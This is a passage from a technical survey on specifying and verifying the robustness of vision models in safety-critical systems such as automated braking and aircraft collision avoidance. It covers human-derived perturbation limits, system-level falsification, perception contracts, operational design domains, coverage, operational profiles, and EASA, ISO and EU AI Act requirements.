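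The second decimal place of these thresholds is not very reliable. For frost, people's accuracy drops at a smaller change than their agreement does, which is odd because accuracy cannot fall unless some answers change. Part of the explanation is that the two tests use different baselines, and sampling error may explain the rest. A threshold from a significance test also depends on the size of the experiment. With fewer participants, a real decline would be harder to detect, so the threshold would be higher and the model would have to tolerate changes that people do not.

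When Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with random subsets of 60% of the images, they got similar curves. They therefore think developers can reuse a threshold for new images of the same kind, but they do not recommend reusing it for a different kind. The limit can change with the kind of image, as it did for frost, where it was 0.61 for the thumbnails instead of 0.84.

The safety team could not reuse the frost threshold for haze. It would need to run an experiment on pictures from its own camera, with cars at the distances that matter, because a small, distant car barely affects a score for the whole picture. The team would also have to convert the result into metres of visibility, because the same haze causes different visual changes in different scenes. However, the haze requirement already includes a human limit in one respect, because visibility depends on what a person can make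 out.

### Checking models against the limit

Hu and colleagues call their requirements machine-verifiable, but they check them by sampling instead of by proof. In one example they tested ResNet50 with Gaussian noise, drawing 200 batches of 50 images. Its accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy versions. The difference of 0.0045 is what they call the reliability distance, and its standard deviation was 0.0061. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true distance is zero or less, they require the estimate plus 1.645 standard deviations to be zero or less:

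$$0.0045+1.645\times0.0061\approx0.0145>0$$

For prediction-preservation the figures were $0.0011+1.645\times0.0045\approx0.0085$, which is also above zero.

The test did not show that ResNet50 satisfies either requirement, which is a weaker result than the paper's conclusion that ResNet50 satisfies neither. The estimated loss of accuracy is less than one standard deviation from zero, so it could be due to chance. Evidence of a violation would require the lower end of the range to be above zero, but it is $0.0045-0.0100=-0.0055$.

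The check is also very hard to pass. A model that loses no accuracy has a true distance of zero and would fail 95% of the time. Even if ResNet50 classified every noisy image correctly, its distance would fall only to −0.0047, and it would still fail if the standard deviation stayed the same. A team could instead specify an acceptable loss in accuracy. With a limit of 2 percentage points, ResNet50 would pass the accuracy check, because 0.0145 is below 0.02.

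The paper compares 13 pre-trained classifiers on the car task, and none satisfied a requirement with 95% confidence. Given how the check works, this is weak evidence of how well they would perform under frost or blur. The estimated distances are more informative, at least for the seven CIFAR-10 models, which lost between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points of accuracy when contrast was altered.

Prediction-preservation exposed a weakness that accuracy did not. For JPEG compression, one network came second of seven on both the existing benchmark and correctness-preservation, but last on prediction-preservation. It kept its label on 93.7% of the altered images, compared with 99.9% of the mildest ones. Some of the paper's other comparisons are weaker. In the text, the RLAT network is at the bottom for JPEG compression, but in the table it is fifth for correctness and first for prediction. The order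 of the six networks tested with Gaussian noise on photographs means little, because their prediction distances lie between −0.0002 and 0.0011, while the ResNet50 example had a standard deviation of 0.0045.

The range of changes in ImageNet-C also differs from the range that people tolerated. Its noise, defocus blur and frost do not reach the strongest changes that people tolerated, but its brightness changes go beyond them. A model's ImageNet-C score therefore leaves out some errors that people would avoid and includes some that people would also make.

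### From labels to locations

A braking system needs to know where the car is, as well as that there is one. When an object moves in the picture, an object detector should move its box by a corresponding amount and leave the label alone. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the human limit to such tasks by splitting detection into finding an object and naming the object found. Precision, the share of a detector's reports that are correct, splits in the same way:

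$$\text{precision}_{\text{detection}}=\text{precision}_{\text{location}}\times\text{precision}_{\text{label given location}}$$

Suppose location precision is 0.90 and label precision is 0.80 on clear images, so detection precision is their product, 0.72. If neither falls in haze, detection precision cannot fall either. *Reliability Requirements*, a web page on the method, proves the general result using the smallest of the human thresholds for the separate tasks. However, detection precision can rise even when one of the separate precisions falls. If location precision fell to 0.85 while label precision rose to 0.90, detection precision would rise to 0.765, even though the detector had become worse at finding objects.

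Separating the requirements for location and labels can help a developer choose between models. Two detectors had the same average precision for people (0.39) on a standard collection of photographs. Scored from 0 to 1 on how well they met the requirements, the first got 0.77 for location and 0.84 for labels, and the second got 0.81 and 0.73. If the vehicle brakes for any obstacle, the second may be the better choice despite its lower label score.

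### When models see better than people

Human performance is a demanding standard only where people do better than models. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people still do. Models trained on huge sets of web images have probably seen most of the distortions in ImageNet-C, so a high score may reflect familiarity. *LAION-C* therefore introduces six distortions that hardly occur on the web. Some cover the picture with shapes or small patches of other photographs, and others rebuild it from tiles or bent lines.

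In a darkened laboratory, 19 students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 classes, for 11,400 trials in total. The researchers also tested 58 vision models. The table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths and includes the best result among the models whose scores the paper lists.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
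| Mosaic of other pictures | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Digital glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes on top | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Patches of other pictures on top | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best model averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best people. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 54.1%, and an older ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, so the result holds only for the strongest models. Comparing the best models with the best people favours the models somewhat, because each student saw only two distortions, which left about six people per distortion against dozens of models. But the gaps for the checkerboard and the shapes are too large for that to explain.

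People also miss information that remains in a distorted image. After Li and colleagues retrained one large network on the same distortions, its accuracy on bent lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. A requirement that covers only the distortions people can handle could therefore set a lower standard for a camera system than the image allows.

A model can reach higher accuracy without recognizing the object the way a person does. The strongest patch setting hides about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then use the background. A vehicle's classifier that learned to infer a car from the surrounding road would do well on hidden cars but would also report cars on empty roads.

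They also measured whether people and models fail on the same images. If $p_o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, the error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of images by chance. If they agree on 88%, $\kappa$ is 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33. The values for models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, far from the maximum of 1. So a camera could match human accuracy on average and still miss cars that any driver would see.

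### Errors that lead to harm

*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) instead derives the limit from the system, by searching for misclassifications that make the system violate its specification. Its main example is an automatic emergency braking system, which must always keep the vehicle at least 2 metres from an obstacle.

The vehicle with the haze requirement can serve to work this out, with invented figures. Suppose it approaches a stationary car at speed $v$, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop 2 metres short, it must detect the car at a distance of at least

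$$D=\frac{v^2}{2\times6}+0.5\,v+2$$

The last column of the table uses the haze formula with distance, at a visibility of 100 metres.

| Speed | Distance at which the vehicle must detect the car | Contrast that survives the haze |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 15.3 m | 63% |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 45.3 m | 26% |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 92.0 m | 6% |

The same haze is therefore a mild test for a slow vehicle but a very hard one for a fast vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a classifier that fails to recognise a car 90 metres away does no harm if it recognises the car by 45.3 metres.

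Dreossi, Jha and Seshia find the errors that matter in three steps:

1. They analyse the system as if the classifier were always right. The vehicle then stops in time if the stationary car comes into view at 45.3 metres or more. If it appears 30 metres away round a bend, even a perfect classifier cannot prevent the violation.
2. They repeat the analysis as if the classifier were always wrong. The vehicle is now safe only where it needs no help, for instance because the other car is in a different lane.
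3. The situations that are safe in the first analysis but not in the second form the "region of uncertainty". The search for misclassifications can concentrate there, and a system-level check determines whether each one leads to a violation.

Within this region, their program varies meaningful features of the scene, such as the car's position and the brightness, and runs the classifier on the resulting images. With the network Inception-v3, it found a misclassified car that was too far away to be a hazard. It also found one that was close and slightly on the wrong side of the road, which could lead to a violation. Because the program samples scenes, it can find failures but cannot prove that none remain.

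The outcome depends on whether the system-level requirement is complete. A vehicle that brakes on empty roads satisfies the 2-metre rule, although the driver behind might run into it. The safety team would have to add a limit on unnecessary braking, which would make some false alarms count as harmful.

Retraining a network can also make the whole system safer even as the network's accuracy falls. In a driving simulator, the researchers connected a braking system to a small network that detected cows on the road with 95% accuracy on test images. They found positions and colours of the obstacle that led to a collision, and retrained the network with images it had misclassified. Two retrained versions reached about 92% accuracy, and neither prevented the collision. But both detected the obstacle earlier than the original network had, so the vehicle hit it more slowly, a benefit that only a test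 of the whole system could reveal.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how wrong a system's perception may be without making the system unsafe. In a precursor to this approach, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues expect complete formal verification of perception models to remain difficult. They instead construct an approximation of the model from the system's safety requirement, data and an analysis of the software that uses the model's output. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for synthesising perception contracts.

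*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $h(x,e)$ be what the perception module reports when the system is in state $x$ and the environment is $e$. Let $R$ be a set of safe states and $E'$ a set of environments. A contract $M$ assigns to each state a set of permitted reports, and has two parts:

- For every state in $R$ and every environment in $E'$, the actual report $h(x,e)$ lies in $M(x)$.
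- If the controller receives any report that $M$ permits, the system stays in $R$.

In the braking example, suppose the perception module estimates the distance to the car, and the vehicle brakes when the estimate falls to 50 metres. At 20 metres per second, it must react by the time the car is 45.3 metres away. The contract can permit estimates that are up to 10% too long, because the vehicle then reacts at 50/1.1 = 45.5 metres. At 20% too long, it reacts at 41.7 metres and hits the car. An estimate that is 20% too short only makes it brake early, at 62.5 metres. The contract can therefore permit larger underestimates than overestimates, which a norm ball cannot represent.

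The contract also lets control engineers prove the second part without looking at images. The first part concerns images, and the evidence for it usually comes from data. Astorga and colleagues tested their contracts on a lane-tracking electric vehicle and a farm robot that follows rows of crops, and report that the contracts generalised well to test images collected while the systems ran. These results don't prove that the first part holds for other images. If haze made the perception module overestimate distances by 20%, the first part would be false.

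Engineers can also use a contract to find which environments the system tolerates. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lighting and weather in which a camera-based landing system remains stable. It replaces the safe set with a Lyapunov function, which shrinks as the aircraft converges on its intended path. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a contract while the system is running to infer the possible states from an observation. If estimates may be up to 20% too short or 10% too long, a reading of 50 metres means the car is between 45.5 and 62.5 metres away, and a cautious controller can act on the lower figure.

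### Robustness as a set of conditions

So far the braking example has changed one thing at a time. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) defines robustness as the largest set of deviations from the expected environment under which a safety property still holds. The deviations might come from a human operator, an unreliable communication channel or an attacker. A system $C$ works as intended in its normal environment $E$ if $C\,\|\,E\models P$, meaning that $C$ and $E$ running together satisfy the property $P$. The system is robust to a deviation if it still satisfies $P$ in the altered environment $E'$.

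The paper computes these sets for systems that move between discrete states, but the definition also applies to braking. Suppose the classifier recognises a car whenever at least 20% of its contrast remains, which is true up to a distance of about 0.54 times the visibility. A wet road reduces deceleration from 6 to 4 metres per second squared. The table gives the lowest visibility at which each vehicle can still stop in time.

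| Top speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 85 m | 116 m |
| 15 m/s | 53 m | 70 m |

The faster vehicle tolerates haze with a visibility of 100 metres on a dry road, and a wet road in clear air, but not both together. Describing this requires a set of combinations of haze and road condition rather than a single limit on haze. The sets also allow a direct comparison of designs. Although both vehicles have the same classifier, the slower one is safe in every condition where the faster one is, and in others as well.

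### Testing the whole system in a simulator

Real vehicles are too complicated for a three-term formula. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) provides software that alters the camera pictures in a driving simulator before they reach the driving network. The network's commands move the simulated vehicle and so determine the next picture. The software records failures such as collisions and lane departures.

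This feedback can make a small error serious. Suppose haze causes a steering error that shifts the vehicle by 1 centimetre per picture. Each error looks trivial when the network is tested on a fixed collection of photographs. But at 30 pictures a second, the vehicle drifts 90 centimetres in three seconds and may leave its lane. In other cases, feedback makes errors less serious because the network corrects its previous error when it processes the next picture.

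*PerturbationDrive* combines the two kinds of limit, using human judgement to cap the strength of the changes and the vehicle's behaviour to determine whether it fails. For each of the 38 static changes, which include fog, blur and rotation, three people independently judged how strong the change could get before they could no longer confidently infer a driving action from the picture. The strongest setting lies just below that point, and the software divides the range into five levels. Three assessors are few compared with Hu's 2,000 participants, though choosing a driving action is closer to the task than choosing between "car" and "not car".

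In its simplest mode, the software raises the strength of a change one level at a time until the vehicle fails. Testing only five levels can miss a failure that occurs between them, like the truck that one network mislabelled only in thin haze. A second mode uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for dangerous combinations of road, change and strength. The changes must be ranked by severity for this search, so Leonhard and colleagues first ran 2,450 scenarios, combining 49 changes, five levels and ten roads, and measured how much each change degraded a network that steers and keeps its distance from other traffic.

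The software also includes moving effects, such as drops that slide down the lens. Their strength is the opacity of the overlay, which ranges from 20% to 100% and is not based on human judgement. Neither scale is in metres of visibility, so the safety team would have to calibrate the levels before using them for the haze requirement.

### When the two limits conflict

At 30 metres per second in haze with a visibility of 100 metres, the vehicle must detect a car that retains 6% of its contrast. If people in an experiment cannot recognise the car under those conditions, a requirement based on human performance allows the classifier to miss it too, and the vehicle still crashes. A classifier that needs 20% contrast recognises the car at about 54 metres, which is enough at speeds up to 22 metres per second on a dry road or 18 on a wet one. The safety team can meet the system's need by slowing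 the vehicle or adding radar. It could also look for a classifier that recognises cars further away in haze than people can. The results of Li, Klein and colleagues make finding one more plausible than it once was.

In clear air, the human limit can be stricter than the vehicle needs. A person can recognise a car 200 metres away, but a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second only needs to detect it at 15 metres. Mistaking a car for a truck is also an error by the human standard, even though the vehicle should brake for both.

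The two limits also treat repeated errors differently. A classifier that misses 1% of pictures might miss one picture in every hundred on each approach, which delays the vehicle's reaction by a fraction of a second. Or it might miss every picture of one car in a hundred, so that the vehicle hits that car. A system-level test can distinguish these cases, but correctness-preservation cannot, because the classifier's average accuracy is the same in both.

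A safety claim should therefore base the required tolerance on what the system needs. Human limits still help a supplier that sells one camera to several manufacturers and does not know their vehicles' speeds or brakes. A failure that people would easily avoid is also worth investigating even if it is harmless on the current vehicle, because the next vehicle may be faster. But a team that tested only changes within both the human limit and the system's limit would leave out dense haze at high speed, where a collision is most likely.

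The system's need also supplies the distance that was missing from the haze requirement. For a vehicle that travels at up to 20 metres per second, the safety team could now write: *in haze down to a visibility of 100 metres, detect a stationary car by the time it is 46 metres away on a dry road, or 62 metres on a wet one.*

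## Which conditions will the system meet, and what must a developer show about them?

The safety team's latest requirement specifies how far away the vehicle must detect a stationary car in haze, but not which other conditions the vehicle may drive in or how often it will meet each one. Developers describe the permitted conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) and their frequencies in an operational profile. A developer can use the ODD to check whether the tests reach every permitted condition, and the profile to calculate how much each condition contributes to the overall failure rate.

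### Parameters, ranges and dependencies

An operational design domain (ODD) gives a range for each parameter, such as speed or visibility. It also has to describe how the parameters depend on one another. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They say some ranges are quite evident, but dependencies can be almost impossible to define in advance when they involve something as complex as weather.

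Dependencies matter even in a small ODD. Suppose the vehicle's ODD allows speeds up to 20 metres per second, visibilities of 100 metres or more, and both dry and wet roads. These ranges permit top speed on a wet road at a visibility of 100 metres. In those conditions, the vehicle would detect a stationary car too late to stop. The team can keep its promise about haze by adding a rule that slows the vehicle down. With $v$ for speed and $V$ for visibility, the ODD becomes

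$$v\le 20,\qquad V\ge 100,\qquad (\text{wet road and } V<116)\ \Rightarrow\ v\le 15$$

The car industry uses "ODD" for the conditions of the whole vehicle. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and reserves "ODD" for those of the learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the component's ODD needs finer detail because developers use it to choose training data and check that the data are complete. This ODD should include each parameter's distribution as well as its range.

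For the vehicle, visibility belongs in the first document. The second document would add the car's width in pixels, the camera's exposure and the contrast left after haze. In objective DA-03, EASA tells the applicant to define these component parameters and trace them to those of the operational domain where applicable. The haze formula provides one such trace, from contrast to visibility. When visibility is 100 metres, a car 54 metres away keeps 20% of its contrast.

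### Checking a situation against the rules

Engineers often write ODDs in YAML, a plain-text format that non-programmers can read but verification tools cannot process directly. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a program that translates ODDs from YAML into the input language of Z3, a solver that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. An engineer can use the program to check whether an ODD contradicts itself or whether the current situation lies inside it.

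Their example is a parking assistant with three rules:

1. The supported conditions are a parking space longer than 12 metres and on a curve.
2. The unsupported conditions are a puddle or snow on the surface, together with a space that lies on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane.
3. The assistant may operate if the first rule holds and the second does not.

The vehicle then reports a snow-covered space 13 metres long, on a curve and on the shoulder. Z3 finds that no values satisfy both the rules and the report, so the situation is outside the ODD.

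Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 tests to compare the program's translations with the expected text. They checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. The program also worked on a carmaker's own specifications, which they could not publish.

A positive answer needs more care than a negative one, because Z3 only has to find *some* values that fit. If the vehicle reports snow but not its location, Z3 can assume a location that the rules allow and find the conditions satisfiable. A vehicle with no data on whether it is on the shoulder would then get permission to park there. The engineer can avoid this by using Z3 to check whether the known facts are compatible with being outside the ODD, and letting the assistant operate only if they are not.

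The solver's result also depends on the report being accurate. If dense haze causes the vehicle's sensors to report visibility of 150 metres when it is really 80, Z3 will reason correctly from the wrong figure and find that visibility is above 100 metres. The safety team therefore needs separate evidence about the visibility sensor, just as it does about the classifier.

### Deriving the conditions from records

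When nobody can write down the dependencies, a developer may still have records of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Christensen and colleagues derive an ODD from such records in four steps:

1. They place a bell-shaped function on each recorded condition. Its value, the affinity, is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 further away. Its width depends on the distance to the nearest other record.
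2. They combine the affinities $\alpha_i(x)$ of a condition $x$ into a single value:

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

   If two records give $x$ affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined affinity is $1-0.4\times0.5=0.8$.

3. If some conditions are known to lie outside the ODD, they narrow the nearby functions until the affinity at each of those points is below a chosen limit.
4. They set a threshold for membership using records that they held back. The developer might choose it so that the ODD wrongly excludes a new condition from the same source at most 10% of the time.

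The researchers tried this on two experimental systems for avoiding collisions between aircraft, one giving vertical advice and the other horizontal. They already knew the true operating ranges, so they could check the result on a million test conditions for each system.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Accepted conditions that were truly inside | over 99% | over 99% |
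| Conditions truly inside that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method almost never accepted a condition outside the known ranges, but it rejected about half of those inside. This is consistent with the 10% limit, which applies to new conditions from the same source as the records. Half the test conditions were instead spread evenly over the ranges and slightly beyond, and the recorded flights did not cover large parts of those ranges. Similarly, a manufacturer that recorded its vehicles during a dry summer would get an ODD that closely fits summer driving and leaves out most haze.

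The simplest alternative is to draw the tightest convex shape around the records, but that shape also includes any gaps between them. Christensen and colleagues tested this by removing one region of the vertical system's conditions. The convex shape accepted 54.7% of test points in the missing region, while their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when they also specified that the region was off limits.

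They warn that the ODD may still include unsafe conditions if no record marks them as outside it. Someone also has to decide which records count as inside. Suppose a vehicle drove through fog with a visibility of 60 metres and had no accident because the road was empty. Counting that drive as inside would put dense fog in the ODD, although the drive gives no evidence that the classifier can detect a car in such fog.

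### Covering every combination

EASA's guidance calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" but gives no method for demonstrating it. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the range of each parameter into intervals, called bins, and requiring at least one test in every combination of bins. To limit the number of combinations, they first merge similar parameters where possible and remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety.

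Their case study, from the German Aerospace Center, is another vertical collision-avoidance system. Its five variables are the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the system's previous advice.

| Step | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed and previous advice held fixed | 192,000 |
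| Combinations classed as unable to lead to a collision removed | 76,416 |
| Remaining combinations with at least one recorded test | 2,001 |

Part of the third step is a limit on altitude. The aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a vertical gap of 100 feet counts as a near collision. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest gap that can still become dangerous is therefore

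$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min(1500,\ 100+53.3\,\tau)\ \text{feet}$$

With 10 seconds left the limit is 633 feet, so nobody has to test a gap of 1,000 feet at that point.

The existing records had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2.62% of the remaining combinations. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, and the result shows that a data set's size is a poor guide to the conditions it contains. The procedure also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

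Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction discards no combination relevant to safety, but that depends on assumptions a certifier might not accept. By far the largest cut comes from assuming that the other aircraft flies level and from ignoring the previous advice, which is one of the system's inputs. The third step also removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart. But if the system wrongly told an aircraft that is below the other and descending to climb, it could create a conflict, and tests limited to converging aircraft would not reveal the error. Similarly, the classifier can cause unnecessary braking on an empty road, so the safety team would be wrong to leave out empty roads because they contain no car to hit.

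Coverage does not show that the system behaves correctly, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. A combination of bins counts as covered after one test, even if the system fails that test. A single pass is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95%. Six camera parameters with 10, 20, 12, 3, 8 and 5 bins give 288,000 combinations, but two photographs in the same combination may show different roads and cars, because the bins describe conditions rather than images.

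### Adding likelihood

A coverage rule gives the same weight to a combination that occurs every day as to one that occurs once a decade. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) take likelihood into account in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the classifier is wrong in each one, and weight the results by the probability that an input falls in the cell:

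$$\text{probability of misclassification per input}=\sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of cell $i$ under the operational profile, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability of an error within that cell. Unlike local robustness, $\lambda_i$ is a proportion and depends on the correct label. If a verifier has proved that every answer in a cell is correct, $\lambda_i$ is zero for that cell.

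The same sum works for conditions as broad as clear air, haze and dense fog. The probabilities and failure rates below are invented.

| Condition | Probability | Failure rate | Contribution | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 11% |
| Haze | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 | 19% |
| Dense fog | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.0060 | 71% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0085 | |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Dense fog occurs only 2% of the time but accounts for 71% of the failures. Eliminating every failure in clear air would reduce the total only from 0.0085 to 0.0076, while halving the failure rate in dense fog would reduce the total to 0.0055.

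The calculation also shows how much the boundary of the ODD matters. If the ODD excludes dense fog and the vehicle always stops in it, the remaining failures amount to 0.0025 over 98% of the original conditions, a rate of about 0.0026. If the vehicle fails to notice one tenth of the dense fog and drives on, the rate rises to about 0.0032. The safety argument should therefore cover the visibility sensor, even though that sensor doesn't detect cars.

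An error in the profile changes the result as much as an error in the classifier's test scores. If dense fog actually occurred 4% of the time, and clear air correspondingly less often, the total for the same classifier would be 0.0145, which is 70% higher. The frequency of fog is also hard to estimate because fog comes in spells. Ten thousand photographs from two foggy mornings show a lot about those mornings but very little about how often fog occurs in a year.

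A developer does not have to test conditions in the same proportions as the profile, as long as the final sum weights them by those proportions. Of 10,000 test photographs taken in proportion to the profile, only 200 would show dense fog. Dividing the 10,000 equally among the three conditions would make the standard error of the total about a third smaller, because most of the uncertainty comes from fog.

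If the camera takes 30 pictures a second, a failure rate of 0.0085 per picture means an error about every four seconds on average. Whether those errors cause harm depends on how they cluster and on how the rest of the vehicle responds, so none of this yet gives an accident rate.

### Cells of pixels and cells of conditions

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated their method on simplified case studies and acknowledged that it is difficult to scale. Its assumptions are especially hard to justify for images.

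The method needs cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label. For the camera, a cell 0.1 wide in every dimension is already too large, because it could contain both a hazy picture of a distant car and the same picture with the car painted out. But there would be far too many smaller cells to test, and almost none of them would ever contain a photograph.

It also needs the probability of each cell, which developers have to estimate from recorded inputs. Kernel density estimation, a common technique, places a small bump of probability on each record and adds up the bumps, much as Christensen and colleagues do for conditions. With three or four parameters, a new input usually lies near some earlier ones. With 65,536 pixels, almost every new photograph is far from all the others, so the estimated probability depends mainly on the width the developer chose for the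 bumps. An estimate based on photographs taken on clear days would also give hazy images a probability close to zero.

Testing also relies on an assumption about how inputs are distributed within a cell. If testers draw pixel arrays evenly from the cell, they will get speckled versions of one photograph, so $\lambda_i$ will measure errors on speckle even if the only real images in the cell are hazy.

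A developer can reduce the number of dimensions by using the latent code of a generative model, but the result then depends on whether the generator renders distant cars in haze correctly. A more practical method is to define the cells by the ODD's parameters, as in the three-condition example, and estimate each failure rate from photographs taken in those conditions. The cells then no longer have a single correct label, and each $\lambda_i$ becomes an average over many roads and cars. If all the fog photographs came from a straight, empty motorway, a developer could learn little about fog in a town from the figure of 0.3.

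### What regulators and standards require

EASA's guidance on covering the whole ODD refers to "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Completeness corresponds to the combinations that Stefani and colleagues count. Representativeness can reasonably be read as requiring the data to reflect how often conditions occur in use, which is the purpose of an operational profile. A set of 10,000 photographs can meet one requirement but not the other, so a developer may need separate sets or explicit weighting.

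That guidance comes from the second issue of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning. In the foreword, EASA calls the contents a first set of usable objectives that "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". Two research projects were meant to help applicants meet such objectives. In one, EASA and Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, examined formal methods in a 2023 report, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises. EASA launched the other, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), in 2022 with Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis to study data completeness, generalisation and robustness.

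Outside aviation, the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part (2021) is an overview, its second (2023) deals with formal methods, and the standards bodies have started a third on statistical methods. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

| Text | Operative words | Status in early October 2026 | Who chooses the perturbations? |
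|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" | Published in March 2024; preparatory guidance | The applicant, by defining the ODD |
| ForMuLA | "does not recommend specific methods or tools" | Report published in 2023; not a rule | The developer |
| MLEAP | "practical methods and tools" (EASA's description) | Research project; not a rule | The developer |
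| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | "how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties" | Published in 2023; voluntary | The developer, by defining the input domain |
| AI Act, Article 15 | "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Act in force; high-risk duties postponed | The provider, subject to later standards |

None of these texts lists perturbations that every system must withstand, and none sets a value of $\varepsilon$ or a minimum visibility.

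EASA is still turning its guidance into rules. It published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, according to its paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). EASA's summary describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act, and mentions no particular perturbations. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains. EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper in June, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems, and took comments until 12 August.

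For aircraft and road vehicles, the AI Act amends the existing product laws instead of applying Article 15 directly. Future rules under those laws must take the Act's requirements into account, and NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards such rules for aviation. The duties do not yet apply to the systems that the Act covers directly. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

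Article 15 also treats accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. One covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which would include haze. The other covers security and names adversarial examples among the threats. A norm-ball proof could support a claim about security if an attacker would really be limited to perturbations within the norm bound, but it would be weak evidence under the paragraph on errors and faults.

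ForMuLA comes closest to connecting formal methods with operating conditions. It shows how formal methods can assess the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of a neural network that predicts the remaining life of mechanical bearings. EASA notes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. According to Stefani and colleagues, ForMuLA also proposes dividing the ODD into parts and checking that each contains enough examples. But its demonstration used only two categories, mission type and operating environment, and relied on visual inspection of a chart to judge the result. It did not specify how finely to divide the ODD.

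It makes sense to let developers choose the perturbations, because a list that suited a car's camera would be useless for a bearing, and a fixed list would encourage developers to train for it. But developers can then choose easy perturbations. The manufacturer could leave haze out of the ODD, or include it and verify only uniform haze, which doesn't obscure distant cars more than near ones as real haze does.

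EASA's September paper suggests questions an authority could ask to expose such choices: what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. For the camera, the manufacturer would have to explain why its ODD stops at a visibility of 100 metres and how the vehicle detects that it has reached that limit. It would also have to show how many photographs it took near the limit, how often the classifier missed a car in them, and where it got its estimate of how often haze occurs.
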